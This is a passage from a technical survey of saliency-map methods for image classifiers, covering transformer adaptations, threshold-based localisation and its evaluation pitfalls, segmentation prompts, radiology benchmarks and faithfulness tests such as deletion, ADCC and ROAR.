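| AGCAM | 0.369 | 0.521 | 0.356 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.542 | 0.370 |

BiCAM beats rollout by a wide margin and AGCAM by a small one. On ImageNet, its lead over AGCAM comes entirely from the test that removes the least important patches first. When the most important patches were removed first, AGCAM did slightly better (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better). This fits BiCAM's design, because the patches it ranks lowest are those that count against the class, and removing them should barely lower the class score.

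BiCAM's localisation results depend heavily on its settings. It uses the last eight of the 12 blocks and softens the attention weights, and Su and Luo tested these choices on PASCAL, one of the datasets in the comparison. Using all 12 blocks lowers the IoU from 0.370 to 0.284, well below AGCAM's, but raises faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.475. Softening the weights further also lowers the IoU and raises faithfulness. BiCAM's lead in faithfulness depends less on the settings, since it beats AGCAM's 0.427 on PASCAL with every tested setting except using only one block.

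Su and Luo also propose using the ratio of positive to negative evidence to detect adversarial images. Their measure is how much the ratio changes from the clean version of the same photograph. It separated altered from clean images with an average score of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but someone defending a real system would not normally have the clean version.

### Do rankings carry over from convolutional networks?

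In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout, each with an outlined object, and explained the class the network predicted. The networks were ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six newer transformers. These six include Swin-B, which limits attention to small windows, and two sizes of EfficientViT, which use linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention. The methods ranged from plain gradients and Grad-CAM to rollout, LIME and RISE. The researchers measured the maps' faithfulness, localisation, stability and concentration, as well as computing time.

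The table shows two localisation scores. The first is the pointing game, scored against a box around the object, and the second is the share of the map's brightness inside the object's outline. VarGrad measures how much each pixel's gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.93, 0.56 | 1.00, 0.51 | 0.55, 0.27 |
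| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.44 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.76, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.39 | 0.92, 0.57 |

A random point scores about 0.61 in this pointing game because the boxes are large and central. A random map has 0.18 of its brightness inside the outline. Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B therefore overstates how well it located the object, since only about half of the map's brightness was on the object. On EfficientViT-B2, its peak landed in the box less often than a random point would.

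The average rank correlation between the methods' pointing-game rankings was 0.35 across all eight networks, where 1 means identical rankings, and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. So a method's success on a convolutional network is weak evidence that it will locate objects well on a transformer. The networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million learned weights, so the type of attention may not explain every difference.

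Stability varied even more. Nishankar and colleagues measured the largest change in a map across three slightly altered copies of each image. For Grad-CAM++, this change averaged 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, but a few extreme images dominate the ViT-B/16 average. In a rerun on 100 images, the median was 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 2.03 on ViT-B/16, while the worst image reached 523. The typical map was therefore about ten times less stable on ViT-B/16, although the averages differ by a factor of about ninety.

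Nishankar and colleagues blame the unstable denominator in Grad-CAM++'s formula, a problem here because the numbers in a token can be negative. They argue that attention across the whole image makes the problem worse, and Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM on Swin-B, which limits attention to small windows. But ViT-B/16 is the only one of the eight networks with a class token, which could contribute to the difference. Their explanation has some support from MaxViT-S, which has no class token but mixes information across the whole image, because Grad-CAM++ was less stable than Grad-CAM there too (1.74 against 0.29).

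The methods designed for transformers worked on fewer models than Grad-CAM. Rollout and AttnLRP, a newer form of relevance propagation, could run only on ViT-B/16, because the other six transformers lack a class token and use kinds of attention for which AttnLRP has no rules. Rollout's maps were the most stable in the test, at 0.09, but they were nearly flat, and its pointing-game score of 0.64 was close to chance. Nishankar and colleagues still recommend Grad-CAM as a low-compute default for locating objects with transformers, except those with linear attention. One of their two faithfulness measures didn't distinguish between the methods, so the recommendation is based mainly on localisation.

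### Models that combine images and text

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It encodes an image and a text separately and scores how well they match, and this score replaces y^c. Score-CAM can explain the score, but CLIP's image encoder has many channels, so gScoreCAM tests only those with the strongest gradients. Eshghi and colleagues warn that such methods are sensitive to the wording of the text. "A dog" and "a dog on grass" produce different scores to explain, so their maps can differ even when both are faithful.

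Other models let text tokens attend directly to image patches, so one can make a map for each word by combining the word's attention to the patches with the gradient of the matching score. Eight of the papers in Wall and colleagues' audit followed the version used for ALBEF, an image-text model, making it the most widely adopted of the 13 adaptations. The zero-gradient problem can recur when the model reads its answer from a class token on the text side, because the gradients for ordinary words can then vanish in the later blocks.

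Models that write text pose a further difficulty, because every new word depends on the words before it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found that a map for "fork" also lit up the plate when the model had already written "plate". Their method starts with a CAM-type map A, which multiplies the features of each image patch by the output layer's weights for the chosen word. It then averages the maps of the earlier words, giving more weight to those most related to the new one, and subtracts a multiple of this average E:

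A − sE

The method chooses s by least squares to make the remainder as small as possible. This removes the part of the map that points in the same direction as E, just as CASE removes the evidence a class shares with its rivals. Finally, a filter removes isolated bright specks by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, giving more weight to values near the median.

Li and colleagues tested the maps on captions that the model Qwen2-VL-2B wrote for 5,000 everyday photographs. One score measures how well the maps for object words overlap the objects' outlines, and another measures how empty the maps are for words like "the" and "is". The combined score rose from 30.14 with plain CAM to 39.1 with the full method. Subtraction alone reached 33.84 and the filter alone 31.57. Replacing their filter with an ordinary Gaussian blur gave 38.16, so the choice of filter matters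 little.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure whether the maps look sensible. They argue that masking tests don't suit such models, because hiding part of the image changes the text that follows. Gu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only the probability of the answer's first token, which works well for yes-or-no questions but less well for a word in the middle of a caption.

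The map's connection to the model's output is also weaker than CAM's. A model of this kind predicts each word from the features at the latest text position, so the final features of the image patches don't feed into the prediction, and the map doesn't divide the word's score among the patches. Subtracting the earlier words' maps could also remove real evidence. If the model wrote "fork" partly because it had recognised a plate, a faithful map for "fork" should include the plate.

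## From heatmap to region: thresholds, boxes and masks

A heatmap gives every location in an image a number, but it doesn't mark an object's boundary. Cutting out an object, or comparing the map with a hand-drawn box, requires deciding which numbers count as inside the object. That decision can affect a localisation score more than the choice between two saliency methods.

### Drawing a box

The usual procedure has five steps:

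1. Normalise the map. Max normalisation divides every value by the largest. Min-max normalisation first subtracts the smallest value, so the result always runs from 0 to 1.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the photograph.
3. Keep the pixels whose values are at or above a threshold τ.
4. Group these pixels into connected components, which are patches of touching pixels.
5. Draw the smallest box that contains the largest component.

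Suppose a map is a single strip of eight cells with values 0.05, 0.18, 0.30, 1.00, 0.55, 0.22, 0.17 and 0.08, and the object fills cells 2 to 7. The table shows the resulting region and its IoU with the object.

| Threshold | Cells kept, max | IoU, max | Cells kept, min-max | IoU, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 to 7 | 1.00 | 3 to 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 3 to 6 | 0.67 | 3 to 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 4 and 5 | 0.33 | 4 and 5 | 0.33 |

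The same heatmap can therefore score anything from 0.33 to 1.00. In a real photograph, a box can be too small in both directions, and the errors multiply. A box that covers two thirds of the object's width and two thirds of its height has an IoU of 0.44, which fails the usual 50% test.

Normalisation matters even more if the map contains negative values. The HiResCAM map from the two-channel example, before the ReLU, is [[12, 0], [−4, 0]]. Max normalisation leaves the zeros at zero, and a threshold of 0.20 keeps only the upper-left cell. Min-max normalisation gives [[1, 0.25], [0, 0.25]]. The same threshold also keeps the two right-hand cells, which contributed nothing to the class score, so the box covers the whole grid.

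### The early ImageNet results

In the ImageNet localisation contest, each guess consists of a class and a box. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of five guesses has both the right class and an IoU of at least 50%. Zhou and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 37.1% on the test set for CAM, whose network was trained without boxes. Gradient maps had an error of 46.4%, and AlexNet trained with boxes had 34.2%.

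CAM's error depended partly on how Zhou and colleagues used their five guesses. With a threshold of 20% of the maximum and one box for each of the five most likely classes, the error was 42.9%. They lowered it to 37.1% with the same network by instead submitting a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and a loose box for the third.

The Grad-CAM paper used a threshold of 15% of the heatmap's maximum. On the ImageNet validation photographs, Grad-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 56.51% on the unmodified VGG-16, against 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt VGG network. Grad-CAM's lead came from the unmodified network classifying more photographs correctly. Among correctly classified photographs, the box was right for 62.5% with Grad-CAM and 64.3% with CAM. CAM also had the lower top-5 localisation error (45.14% against 46.41%).

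### Why image labels don't settle the region

Many researchers then tried to make CAM's maps cover whole objects instead of their most distinctive parts. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argue that this problem has no general solution if the only labels are for whole images.

Their argument treats a photograph as a collection of patches. Suppose a perfect learner knows, for every kind of patch, the probability that a photograph containing it has the label "duck", and uses this probability as the map. Choe and colleagues prove that a threshold can separate the duck from the background only if

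p(duck | patch of the duck) ≥ p(duck | patch of background)

for every such pair of patches. Water may break this condition, because it often appears in photographs of ducks. Suppose a collection contains 100 patches of webbed feet, 60 from duck photographs and 40 from photographs of geese. It also contains 1,000 patches of water, 800 of them from duck photographs. The feet then score 0.6 and the water 0.8, so any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water.

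The problem arises when the background predicts the label better than part of the object does. Choe and colleagues attribute it to feet being less common than water in duck photographs, but that isn't quite enough, because if only ducks had webbed feet, the feet would score 1 however rarely they were visible.

Adding different training photographs can fix this. With 1,000 more patches of water from photographs without ducks, the water's score falls to 800/2,000, or 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 separates it from the feet. Choe and colleagues recommend collecting such photographs. Without them, a method needs another source of information about where objects are, and researchers often provided it by checking boxes while they tuned their methods. One team chose its threshold by "observing a few qualitative results", and others compared settings on the test set.

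### How a fixed threshold creates apparent progress

A method can also appear to improve localisation by making its maps brighter. Taking the square root of every value in the example strip gives approximately 0.22, 0.42, 0.55, 1.00, 0.74, 0.47, 0.41 and 0.28. The cells' ranking by value is unchanged, so the map contains no new information about where the object is. But at a fixed threshold of 0.20, the box now covers all eight cells, and its IoU rises from 0.67 to 0.75. With the best threshold for each map, both score 1.00.

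Choe and colleagues found this pattern in real maps. HaS and ACoL, which hide parts of the image or its features during training, spread the brightness from a duck's face over its body. With the best threshold for each map, their boxes were not much better than CAM's.

Published comparisons often mixed such changes with real ones. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, lists the rules that earlier work used. The CAM paper set the threshold at 20% of the maximum and the CutMix paper at 15%. CutMix's code used min-max normalisation, although the paper described max normalisation. Choe and colleagues could not determine the threshold in the code for two other methods.

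They therefore proposed measures that don't depend on a threshold fixed in advance. For datasets with boxes, BoxAcc(τ, δ) is the share of photographs whose box at threshold τ has an IoU of at least δ. The new measure takes the best threshold for the dataset as a whole:

MaxBoxAcc(δ) = max over τ of BoxAcc(τ, δ)

The original version uses δ = 0.5 and the largest connected component. MaxBoxAccV2, from the extended study, averages the results for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It also draws a box around every component and counts the best match, so the object doesn't have to form the largest bright patch.

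For datasets with outlined objects, PxAP (pixel average precision) uses every threshold. At each threshold, precision is the share of kept pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are kept. PxAP is the area under the precision-recall curve. In the strip, every cell of the object is brighter than both background cells, so PxAP is 1 before and after taking square roots.

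### The re-test

Choe and colleagues then compared CAM with five later methods on ImageNet, the CUB collection of bird photographs and a subset of OpenImages. They used three networks for each dataset and tried 30 random settings for every combination of method, network and dataset. They chose the best settings using a small set of photographs with boxes or outlines, separate from the test set.

They also tested two simple alternatives. One was a few-shot model trained directly on the small labelled set that the other methods used only for tuning. The other was a blurred blob in the centre of every photograph. The table shows the percentages from both versions of the study.

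| Method | All datasets, original | ImageNet, original | All datasets, extended | ImageNet, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.8 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| Best later method | 64.0 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| Few-shot model | 75.7 | 66.3 | 72.3 | 65.6 |
| Centred blob | 52.3 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 48.9 |

None of the later methods was clearly better than CAM. The paper on one of them, ADL, had reported raising top-1 localisation on birds from 49.4% to 62.3%, but the method averaged 0.1 points below CAM across the original re-test. The task is also easy, since the centred blob located more than half of the ImageNet objects without using the network or the photograph. CAM scored only about 11 points higher there.

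The few-shot model's large lead comes mostly from the bird dataset, where it scored 92.0% and the best later method scored 70.8%. Every photograph there shows a bird, so five labelled photographs for each of 200 species amount to 1,000 examples of the same kind of object. On ImageNet, the few-shot model led by less than three points in the original study. Choe and colleagues still reasonably conclude that someone with a few boxes may do better to train on them than to use them for tuning.

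### Choosing the threshold without boxes

MaxBoxAcc removes the advantage of a lucky fixed threshold, but it finds the best threshold using the test set's boxes, which a real user wouldn't have. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) objects to this and to using hand-drawn boxes to choose the trained network.

Otsu's method instead sets the threshold separately for each map. It tries every split of the values into a bright and a dark group, and picks the one that leaves the least variation within the groups. On the example strip it keeps only the cells with 1.00 and 0.55, for an IoU of 0.33. This mistake is more likely when a map has a sharp peak, because the peak differs more from the rest of the object than the rest of the object does from the background. Murtaza and colleagues report that Otsu's method underestimates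 how well the maps can locate objects.

Their own solution is to estimate boxes automatically for a validation set, use them to choose the network and the threshold, and apply that threshold to the test photographs. One version uses CLIP to make a CAM-type map from the class name, thresholds it with Otsu's method and takes the largest box. Another uses Selective Search, an older algorithm that merges similar neighbouring regions and needs no training. The table shows MaxBoxAcc for CAM on a ResNet-50.

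| Boxes for choosing the network | Boxes for choosing the threshold | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn, validation set | Hand-drawn, test set | 70.40% | 64.06% |
| Hand-drawn, validation set | Hand-drawn, validation set | 69.20% | 63.88% |
| Estimated with CLIP | Estimated with CLIP | 67.98% | 63.88% |
| Estimated with Selective Search | Estimated with Selective Search | 22.79% | 45.91% |

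Using the test boxes to set the threshold raised the score by only 1.2 points on birds and 0.2 on ImageNet, so for this method the objection is right in principle but has little effect on the results. CLIP's boxes worked almost as well as hand-drawn ones, although their average IoU with the real boxes was only 64% to 69%. Selective Search's boxes were too poor to be useful.

The choice of network matters because localisation often peaks early in training and gets worse while classification is still improving. When Murtaza and colleagues chose the network by its classification accuracy, CAM scored 29.37% on birds and 46.83% on ImageNet.

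They also warn against counting every box above an IoU of 50% as equally good. On ImageNet, CAM had slightly more correct boxes than HaS (64.06% against 63.77%), but HaS had the higher average IoU (58.49% against 57.89%).

### Localisation in 2025 and 2026

For convolutional networks, little has changed since 2020. In November 2025, Oh and Noh measured a MaxBoxAccV2 of 63.53% for CAM on a ResNet-50, close to the 63.7% in Choe and colleagues' extended study. Adding Oh and Noh's separate sigmoid head raised the score to 64.73%. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) still applies the measure, to bounding boxes around birds.

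The larger gains have come from networks with different pretraining. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) uses a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million unlabelled photographs with the DINOv2 procedure. It keeps the transformer's weights fixed and adds a small layer that divides each patch among three maps (foreground, background and ambiguous), with shares that add up to 1. The ambiguous map is for things that stand out but aren't the labelled object, such as the person wearing a suit when the label is "suit".

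Training uses only image labels. It requires the average foreground features to predict the right class and the average background features not to. The second condition adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right class computed from the background. This penalty grows as p approaches 1.

The table shows the share of correct boxes when the class is known. TS-CAM is an earlier transformer method, and GenPromp uses the image generator Stable Diffusion.

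| Method | Pretrained network | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | VGG-16 | 59.0% | 55.1% |
| TS-CAM | DeiT-S | 67.6% | 87.7% |
| GenPromp | Stable Diffusion and EfficientNet-B7 | 75.0% | 98.0% |
| TriLite | DeiT-S | 71.7% | 95.1% |
| TriLite | ViT-S with DINO | 73.2% | 95.9% |
| TriLite | ViT-S with DINOv2 | 77.9% | 98.5% |

So the finding that nothing clearly beats CAM no longer holds, though much of the improvement comes from the pretrained network. Replacing DeiT-S with the DINOv2 transformer raised TriLite's ImageNet result by 6.2 points, while removing both the ambiguous map and the background penalty lowered it by only 1.4. The comparison also lacks a few-shot model trained on the same DINOv2 features, so we can't tell whether training on a few boxes still improves results more than a better method does.

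A more precise map can score worse when it is evaluated with boxes. If a branch crosses a bird, TriLite leaves the branch dark and splits the bird into two patches, so the box may cover only one of them. Merging all the bright patches into a single box raised the result on birds by 0.7 points. On ImageNet, merging can be a mistake because it may put several apples in one box.

TriLite's maps don't explain its classifications, because a separate branch predicts the class from the transformer's class token without using the three maps. Sabaghi and Oramas also note that the maps aren't specific to a class, so in a photograph with a cat and a dog, they may highlight both animals.

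### Growing seeds into masks

A box shows only roughly where an object is, and many applications need a mask, which marks the object pixel by pixel. One approach treats the most reliable parts of the heatmap as seeds. It labels pixels above a high threshold as the object and pixels below a low threshold as background, and ignores those in between.

Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.10 divide the example strip into two object cells (4 and 5), two background cells (1 and 8) and four undecided cells. A segmentation network then trains on partial labels like these from many photographs. If it learns from them that brown fur belongs to dogs, it can extend the mask to fur in the undecided cells. SPG, one of the methods in Choe and colleagues' re-test, uses a pair of thresholds in this way during training.

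"Grad-CAM" used its maps as seeds for SEC (seed, expand and constrain), a segmentation method by Kolesnikov and Lampert. SEC trains a network to match the seeds, expand each class to a plausible size, and follow visible boundaries in the photograph.

Training on labels from a heatmap can improve the regions considerably. In Sabaghi and Oramas's comparison on OpenImages, CAM had a PxAP of 58.0%. F-CAM, which trains a decoder on labels derived from CAM to produce full-resolution maps, reached 72.1%, close to TriLite's 73.3%. But if the seeds lie on the background, such as the water around a duck, training can spread the error across more of it. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports that thresholds still affect both the method's seeds and its boxes, though the method located objects better than three competing methods at every threshold tested.

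### XRAI: ranking segments

XRAI, which Andrei Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes its boundaries from the photograph. It divides the image into overlapping segments of several sizes and computes a pixel map with integrated gradients, using both a black and a white baseline. It then builds up a region by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest attribution per new pixel:

gain of segment s = (sum of attributions over the new pixels in s) / (number of new pixels in s)

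Suppose a dog's face has a total attribution of 12 over 30 pixels, and its body has 20 over 100. The face has a gain of 0.4 and the body 0.2, so XRAI adds the face first, although the body has the larger total. Once the face has been added, if another segment contains the face and part of the neck, only the neck pixels count toward that segment's gain.

The result ranks the whole image, and the user chooses the cutoff. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, shows XRAI and Grad-CAM maps for ten chest X-rays. The two methods mostly highlight similar places but sometimes differ in extent and strength. For XRAI, the study displays only regions at or above the 70th percentile. A 70th-percentile cutoff taken over all the pixels keeps about 30% of the image whether the abnormality is large, small or absent. Five of the ten X-rays were false alarms,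 and their maps still had highlighted regions.

XRAI's segments can make a map look more trustworthy than it is. In a photo of a dog, the highlighted region follows the dog's outline because the segmentation algorithm found that outline. The map highlights a whole segment even if the network used only part of it.

### Heatmaps as prompts for SAM2

A general-purpose segmenter can also supply the boundary. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) produces a mask of whatever the user indicates. *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025) describes three kinds of prompt: points to include or exclude, a box, and a rough mask. SAM's successor, SAM2, accepts the same kinds. *SAMSEM* (2026), which adapts SAM2 to trace the metal lines in computer chips, explains that one part of the model encodes the image, another encodes the prompts, and a decoder combines them into a mask.

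Two thresholds can turn a heatmap into such prompts. Locations above the upper threshold become include points, those below the lower one become exclude points, and SAM2 labels the rest. In the example strip, the include points would come from cells 4 and 5 and the exclude points from cells 1 and 8. The exact thresholds should matter less than they do for boxes, because a point anywhere on the dog may be enough for SAM2 to segment the whole dog.

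*Auto-Prompting SAM for Weakly Supervised Landslide Extraction* (2025) uses a single threshold with the original SAM. The method finds the bright patches in a CAM heatmap of the terrain, puts a point at the centre of each patch and combines these points with boxes. It uses both because an incomplete heatmap gives misleading boxes, while trees, rocks and buildings can lead to unevenly placed points.

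The segmenter can also select the wrong object from a correct point, since a point on a dog's collar could refer to the collar or the dog. And because SAM2 learned to draw boundaries from masks, a pipeline that includes it no longer learns about regions from image labels alone. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the mask, but the outline comes from SAM2 and is not evidence that the classifier used everything inside it.

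### Saliency maps and radiologists

Doctors might use a heatmap to find the abnormality that a network has detected, so the heatmap needs to mark the right place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on X-rays with ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined the findings as the reference, and three others outlined them independently to show how closely experts agree.

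Saporta and colleagues turned each map into a region with Otsu's method. They got similar results with the threshold that gave the best overlap on a validation set. For each finding, they compared the maps and the second group of radiologists with the reference, using only X-rays on which the network had detected the finding correctly.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination, but its mean IoU was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists', in relative terms. Its hit rate, which measures how often the brightest point fell on the finding, was 29.4% lower than theirs. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the mean IoU was 76.2% lower. Small findings and complicated shapes were the hardest in general, as one would expect from a coarse grid.

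The network could classify a finding well and still localise it poorly. It detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But its maps of them had a mean IoU of 0.163, and the brightest point was on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Across findings, the maps tended to be better when the network was more confident.

For two findings, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference better than the radiologists did. For one of them, consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 56.1% higher. The map may not have been more accurate than a specialist, because the edges of such findings are often unclear. A radiologist whose outline differs from the first two radiologists' reference gets a lower IoU even if both outlines are reasonable.

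Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the saliency method caused the poor localisation. DenseNet-121 normally has the architecture CAM requires, and if it did here, Grad-CAM's weighting rule wasn't at fault. The network may have relied on something other than the finding, or the coarse grid and the threshold may have distorted the region. A doctor would be right to distrust the map in either case, but an engineer would need to know the cause.

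### Why overlap can't measure faithfulness

IoU measures how well a region overlaps an object, not how the network reached its answer. The score is high either when the network uses the object, the map shows this correctly and the threshold cuts the map in the right place, or when errors happen to cancel out.

A faithful map can therefore score badly, as may have happened when HiResCAM got a slightly lower IoU than Grad-CAM. If a network relies only on a dog's face, and the face fills 20% of the box around the dog, a map that marks exactly the face has an IoU of 0.20 and counts as a failure. In the duck example, the perfect learner's map is brightest on the water because water is better evidence for the label than feet are.

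An unfaithful map can also score well. The centred blob finds half of the objects in ImageNet, and TriLite finds more than three quarters with maps that its classifier never uses. Choe and colleagues also tested gradient methods on OpenImages, after blurring the maps heavily. Plain gradients averaged 54.8% PxAP and guided backpropagation 54.2%, both well above the blob's 46.7%. Yet guided backpropagation's maps stay almost the same when random numbers replace the network's weights. They can still find objects because objects tend to have more edges than their surroundings.

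Treating better overlap as a sign of a more faithful map assumes that the classifier relies on the object, which is what the map is supposed to test. That assumption may hold on average for good classifiers, but people often make saliency maps because they suspect that the classifier relies on something else, such as a source tag or the snow under a snowmobile. In those cases, choosing the method with the best overlap favours the one most likely to hide the problem. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* similarly notes that, in X-rays of bones and joints, a highlight in an anatomically plausible place doesn't establish that the network relies on the abnormality, since normal anatomy or an image artefact could also cause it.

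Location is a fair test of a heatmap's faithfulness when the researcher knows independently which part of the image the network can use. For example, in the network with its lower rows blocked, a heatmap that highlighted a second animal in the area the network could not use was clearly wrong, although an ordinary localisation test would have counted a box around that animal as a success.

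## Testing the maps: faithfulness scores and usefulness to people

Nobody knows independently which parts of an ordinary photograph a network used, so researchers test a saliency map indirectly. They alter the image according to the map and check whether the network's output changes as expected. The main difficulty is separating the effect of removing evidence from the effect of making the image look unnatural.

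### Deletion and insertion

A tester removes or adds a few per cent of the pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and records the class probability after each step. A map scores well on deletion if the probability drops sharply early on, and on insertion if it rises early. Only the order of the pixels counts, so squaring every value in a map that runs from 0 to 1 would make it look very different without changing either score.

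The two scores can disagree even when the network responds sensibly to every altered image. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 1 if the eyes and muzzle of at least one dog are both visible, and 0 otherwise. The table treats the photograph as four equal parts and compares two rankings of them.

| Ranking | Probability as parts disappear | Deletion (lower is better) | Probability as parts appear | Insertion (higher is better) |
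|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes 1, muzzle 1, eyes 2, muzzle 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |
| Eyes 1, eyes 2, muzzle 1, muzzle 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |

A ranking does best on insertion by completing one dog quickly, and best on deletion by spoiling both dogs quickly. Neither ranking is wrong about what the network can use. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, which would give both rankings zero and hide the difference between them.

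Real maps show a similar split, which Novello and colleagues tentatively attribute to where each test starts. Deletion starts from the full photograph, so it favours a sharp map that picks out the few areas whose removal lowers the network's score most. Insertion starts from almost nothing, so it favours a spread-out map, which also restores secondary evidence that helps the network.

### Average drop and the map that shows everything

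Average drop keeps what the map highlights instead of removing it. The tester multiplies the photograph by the map, so that dark areas of the map turn black, and compares the new class probability o with the original p. The drop for one image is

max(0, p − o) / p × 100

For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 25%. A companion measure, average increase (also called increase in confidence), is the share of images for which o is higher than p.

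The easiest way to get a low drop is to hide nothing. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with Fake-CAM, which equals 1 everywhere except for a single zero in the top-left corner, whatever the photograph, class or network. They compared it with real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The table shows their results for VGG-16, in per cent.

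| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 53.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 81.66 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 0.01 |

Fake-CAM's average increase is close to 50% because a tiny change to a photograph raises the probability about as often as it lowers it, and the measure counts any rise, however small. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat every real method on both measures for all six networks they tried, but their figures for average increase show exceptions on two. On ResNet-101, Score-CAM scored 47.93% and Fake-CAM 43.98%. On ResNeXt-101, both Score-CAM (47.70%) and Grad-CAM++ (42.63%) beat Fake-CAM (42.43%). Fake-CAM does badly on the deletion score because its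 map has the same value almost everywhere, which gives no useful order for removing pixels.

Their remedy, ADCC, combines average drop with two other quantities. Complexity is the average brightness of the map. Coherency measures whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the photograph multiplied by its own map, using the correlation between the two maps. With all three on a scale from 0 to 1, ADCC is the harmonic mean

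3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop) )

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero whenever one of its terms is. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its complexity is nearly 1. ADCC uses one minus complexity, so Fake-CAM's score is nearly zero.

A slightly less crude fake, HalfCAM, gets around this. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested it in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. The map is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying a photograph by it dims the photograph, which networks usually still recognise. If the drop were zero, the ADCC formula would give 3 / (1 + 2 + 1), or 0.75, almost exactly what Grad-CAM scored on ResNet-50 in Poppi and colleagues' test (75.27%). Domeniconi and colleagues found that HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs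 and four networks.

ADCC also penalises maps that are bright over a large area, regardless of whether they are faithful. If a network recognises a beach from the sand, the sea and the sky together, a correct map is bright nearly everywhere, so its high complexity lowers its score.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost in a removal test is due to the altered images being unlike the training images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information about the class, and the original network failed mainly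 because it had not been trained on such images.

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), makes this correction for every saliency method:

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

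Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest makes accuracy fall quickly, even after retraining, because the network no longer has the information it needs. Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 versions of pixel-level methods on three collections of photographs, which took well over a thousand training runs. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps from noisy copies of an image, and SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of those maps, clearly beat it. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps themselves, did worse than a single map. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

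An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows why retraining can matter. They built data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. When they removed features in ranked order without retraining the model, accuracy fell early, as it would with a good ranking. When they retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

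Retraining also means that the maps are scored using a different network from the one that produced them. Suppose a classifier recognises snowmobiles by the snow, and a faithful map marks the snow. If the snow is removed from the images, a new network trained on them can learn to recognise the vehicle instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that accuracy may not drop until every copy of redundant information is gone. They suggest looking for a sudden fall at higher levels of removal.

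### What the holes give away

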